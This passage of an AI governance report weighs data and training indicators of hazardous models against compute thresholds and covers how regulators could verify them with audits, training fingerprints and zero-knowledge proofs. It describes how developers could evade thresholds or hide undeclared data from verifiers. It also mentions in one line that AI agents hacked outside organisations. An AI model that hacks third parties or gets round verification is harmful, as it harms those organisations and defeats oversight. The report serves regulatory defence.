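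Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify the same problem with training methods. Current estimates of how much compute various techniques save come from experiments designed for other purposes. Methods such as distillation also complicate comparisons at fixed compute, because the result depends on whether the compute used to train the stronger model is counted. Researchers could report results with and without that compute.

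### Predictions, added value and repeats

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results makes an indicator look better than it is. In the set of 23 protein models, a threshold of 10^21 FLOP worked well partly by chance. The risk of mistaking a useless indicator for a useful one grows with the number tested. If researchers test 20 useless indicators, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

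Researchers can test an indicator by registering their predictions before any evaluation starts. They would write down the indicator, its threshold and the outcome that counts as dangerous, and deposit the list of flagged models with a third party. Evaluators would then test the models without knowing which ones are on the list. New models are best for this because nobody could have adjusted the threshold to fit them.

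An indicator meant to supplement compute also has to identify hazardous models that compute misses. Suppose a compute threshold flags 6 of 10 hazardous models, and a data indicator flags 9, including the same 6. The data indicator adds 3 hazardous models. If it also adds 60 harmless ones, the regulator has to carry out 63 more evaluations, or 21 for each additional hazardous model. Another indicator might make fewer errors overall but flag the same hazardous models as compute, and so identify no additional ones. The most direct test is to compare models with similar compute and check whether those with the indicator are more often hazardous.

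No result will stay valid for long. A study finished in mid-2024 could have concluded that reinforcement learning mattered little, a few months before OpenAI released o1. Researchers should therefore retest the old threshold, unchanged, on each year's new models before anyone proposes a better one. Reuel and colleagues likewise suggest checking the accuracy of predictions based on past trends.

### What developers report

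A well-tested indicator is of little use if developers can misreport it. Compute is the easiest indicator to measure, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report.

Developers can include sensitive details in reports to a regulator because the regulator can keep them confidential. The quality of these reports depends on the developer answering honestly and the regulator asking good questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office formally questioned both companies after their agents had hacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Fines under the AI Act, which can reach €15 million or 3% of global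 turnover, whichever is higher, give developers a reason to answer truthfully. But they deter false reports only if someone has a reasonable chance of discovering the falsehoods.

European law requires public summaries of training data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that the template covers the types and sizes of data, the main sources, synthetic data and the removal of illegal content. Because anyone can read the summaries, the European Commission asks for a narrative rather than technical detail, to protect trade secrets. The summaries mainly serve copyright holders and others with legal interests in the data, so a regulator can't expect them to show whether the data includes dangerous biology.

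The summaries often fall short even of their own purpose. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, grades them with a method from a peer-reviewed paper. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but for which the group found none. Small, open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the highest grades. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summaries got similar grades.

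AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes gaps in the summaries that developers published. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages the models had learned from. No developer listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter illegal content, so readers can't know whether it did. Google covered a family of models with one document, even though it had trained them differently.

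A summary at this level of detail would almost never reveal the kind of data that matters for biology. In the protein experiments, proteins from virus families that infect humans made up only 0.11% of the sequences. A developer could leave these out and describe the rest accurately, and the summary would still look complete. A precise public list of hazardous datasets would help people who want to misuse them, so a confidential report is a better place for this information.

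Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* reports that the Commission won't audit the content of training data, but can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of independent scientists. Complaints work reasonably well for copyright, since an author may recognise a passage in a model's output, but nobody is in a similar position to notice that a developer used a restricted set of virus measurements.

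### Audits

An auditor with access to the data, code and training records can answer much more specific questions than one who has only a summary. But the developer has to reveal its most valuable secrets to the auditor, though not to the public. A secure computer system that the auditor can query but not copy from would reduce the risk of leaks.

The amount of data is a practical obstacle to auditing a training set. Reuel and colleagues describe a tool for searching a training set of 1.6 terabytes, whereas FineWeb, a public collection of English text, takes up 45 terabytes. Searching for known virus sequences is easier than recognising every document that could contribute to a weapon, so an audit suits a narrow data indicator better than a broad one.

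An audit of a dataset also doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset and train on another. To rule this out, someone has to verify that the model's final parameters came from training on the audited data.

### From data to parameters

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of verifying what data a model was trained on and proposes a partial solution. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The verifier then checks whether the data could have produced the checkpoints.

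One check uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For a piece of text d and a given checkpoint, the method calculates:

memorisation of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

If the developer used d between two checkpoints, this value should jump at the second one. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data. The developer must also derive the random starting parameters and the order of the data from a code calculated from the dataset, so that it cannot start with the finished model and work backwards to a harmless-looking dataset that would appear to produce it. If something looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the results.

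The new checks took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not including any repeated segments. The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The memorisation check revealed when a developer had skipped data it claimed to have used, but not when it had added data, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of the training revealed additions if the verifier picked a segment where data had been added. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data during training.

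Missing small additions is a serious weakness for a biological data indicator. A method from 2026 deals with it better. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the training software record a fingerprint of the parameters and of the data at every update. The system repeats a random sample of the updates and checks that each has the recorded result. If it repeats a share q of the updates, and k updates used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is roughly:

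1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1%, the chance of detection is about 10% for 10 such updates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. If a developer of a protein model hid the human-virus data in 165 of 150,000 updates (0.11%), the chance would be about 81%. If the developer spread the same data over more updates, as in ordinary training, detection would be nearly certain.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. In runs spread over two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier who has only the finished model can detect undeclared data, but also needs access to the training data to confirm that a developer withheld particular material. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a scrambled program that signs the records, which is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof. A 19% increase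 in training time would also be expensive for a run costing tens of millions of dollars, although the overhead might differ at that scale.

### Proofs that reveal almost nothing

In principle, a developer could prove a claim about training without showing anyone the data or parameters by using a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first commits to the data and parameters by publishing codes that would no longer match if the developer changed either. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer then proves that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can later get provably correct answers to questions about the data or model, which could include whether the data contains sequences from a restricted list.

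The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network, so proving 150,000 steps would take more than four years. *ZKPROV* (2025) avoids this by proving that a developer used a particular approved dataset, without proving how the training was carried out. This suits a hospital that wants a model trained on certified records, but a regulator worried about hazardous data would also need to know that the developer had used no other data.

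Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's test result rather than how the model was trained. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the score is correct. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method can't confirm a data indicator, but it could make capability evaluations more trustworthy, including those that researchers use as the outcome when they test an indicator.

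| Way of checking | What the developer has to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | Answers to the regulator's questions | Depends on honesty |
| EU public summary | An outline of the data, to everyone | Too vague to show small datasets |
| Audit | Data, code and records, to the auditor | The developer may have used other data |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints, to the verifier | Misses small additions and excludes reinforcement learning |
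| Method of Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints, and the data for some claims | Tested only up to 2 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Almost nothing | Too slow for large models |
| Proof of a test score | The architecture and the score | No information about the training data |

Ansari ranks cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature tools for governing AI. For the next few years, a regulator will probably have to combine confidential reports with occasional audits, and could ask developers to keep the fingerprints that would allow a later check. An auditor can use code and training logs to check a developer's conduct, such as whether it penalised suspicious reasoning, without searching all the data.

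### How developers adapt

An indicator that predicts danger well in a study may stop doing so once legal duties depend on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers can change the indicator without changing the danger, because the two are only associated. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that the European compute threshold encourages developers to get their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

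In the example with 1,000 models, suppose the developers of 5 of the 9 flagged hazardous models find a way around the indicator, while the developers of harmless models don't try to. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%, and fewer than 4% of the flagged models are hazardous. This drop could not have been predicted from a study of models built before the law. The effect might be smaller in practice, because most developers of hazardous models don't know that their models are hazardous or intend them to be, but they would still have a financial reason to avoid regulation.

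Pistillo and Villalobos examine four kinds of technique that could be used to get around compute thresholds. Developers can fine-tune a model heavily, reuse what an earlier model has learned, enlarge an existing model instead of starting again, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. These are all ordinary engineering practices, but they become loopholes when a law doesn't specify whether the compute involved counts, or when it excludes the earlier model because that model was below the threshold.

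They propose adjusting the compute count. For a model that reuses an earlier one, they would assume a saving of up to about tenfold, so a new model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold. They suggest that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. However, a developer could stay just below each new limit, for example by stopping fine-tuning at 14%. The adjustments would also need regular updates, because the savings are rough estimates and techniques change.

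Before a data or training indicator becomes law, a regulator could pay a team to try to avoid it by building a model that has a harmless stand-in for the dangerous capability but doesn't meet the indicator's definition. If the team has to spend a lot more money or accept much worse performance, the indicator is likely to be hard to avoid in practice. If the team succeeds within a week by renaming a dataset or switching to a similar method, lawmakers should revise the definition. Some changes developers make to avoid an indicator are useful. If they leave out hazardous data they didn't need, for example, the rule has reduced the risk without any evaluations.

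### Introducing duties in stages

A weak indicator can justify a light duty, so lawmakers could act before a full set of studies is complete. They could begin by requiring developers to report the indicator confidentially, with no further consequences. This would give researchers the data to test it, including data on models that turn out to be harmless. Developers would have less reason to manipulate a report that has little effect on them, though some would expect stricter rules to follow.

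During this stage the regulator would evaluate a sample of flagged and unflagged models. If the indicator flagged hazardous models that compute thresholds missed, without requiring too many evaluations per hazardous model found, a flag could then trigger an evaluation. Heavier burdens, such as security requirements or limits on release, would depend on the result of that evaluation. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar division of roles between compute thresholds and measured capabilities.

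Lawmakers should set the standard for each step in advance. Otherwise supporters could call almost any result good enough, and opponents could always ask for another study. A legislature might, for example, make evaluations mandatory only if a registered test shows a sensitivity of at least 90% and no more than 25 evaluations for each additional hazardous model found. The exact numbers are a political choice, because choosing them means weighing the burden on harmless projects against the danger of missing a hazardous model.

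Europe introduced its training-data summaries in stages. According to Mondaq, the duty began in August 2025, enforcement followed a year later, and developers of older models have until August 2027. These stages gave companies time to prepare, but moving from one to the next did not depend on evidence that the summaries were useful.

A law also needs fixed dates for review. Ansari points out that the AI Act contains no formula for updating its compute threshold, while the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so an annual review would be more suitable. At each review the regulator could publish the indicator's error rates on the past year's models. Any duty attached to the indicator would lapse unless the legislature or the regulator renewed it, so an indicator that had stopped working wouldn't stay in force because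 nobody had removed it.
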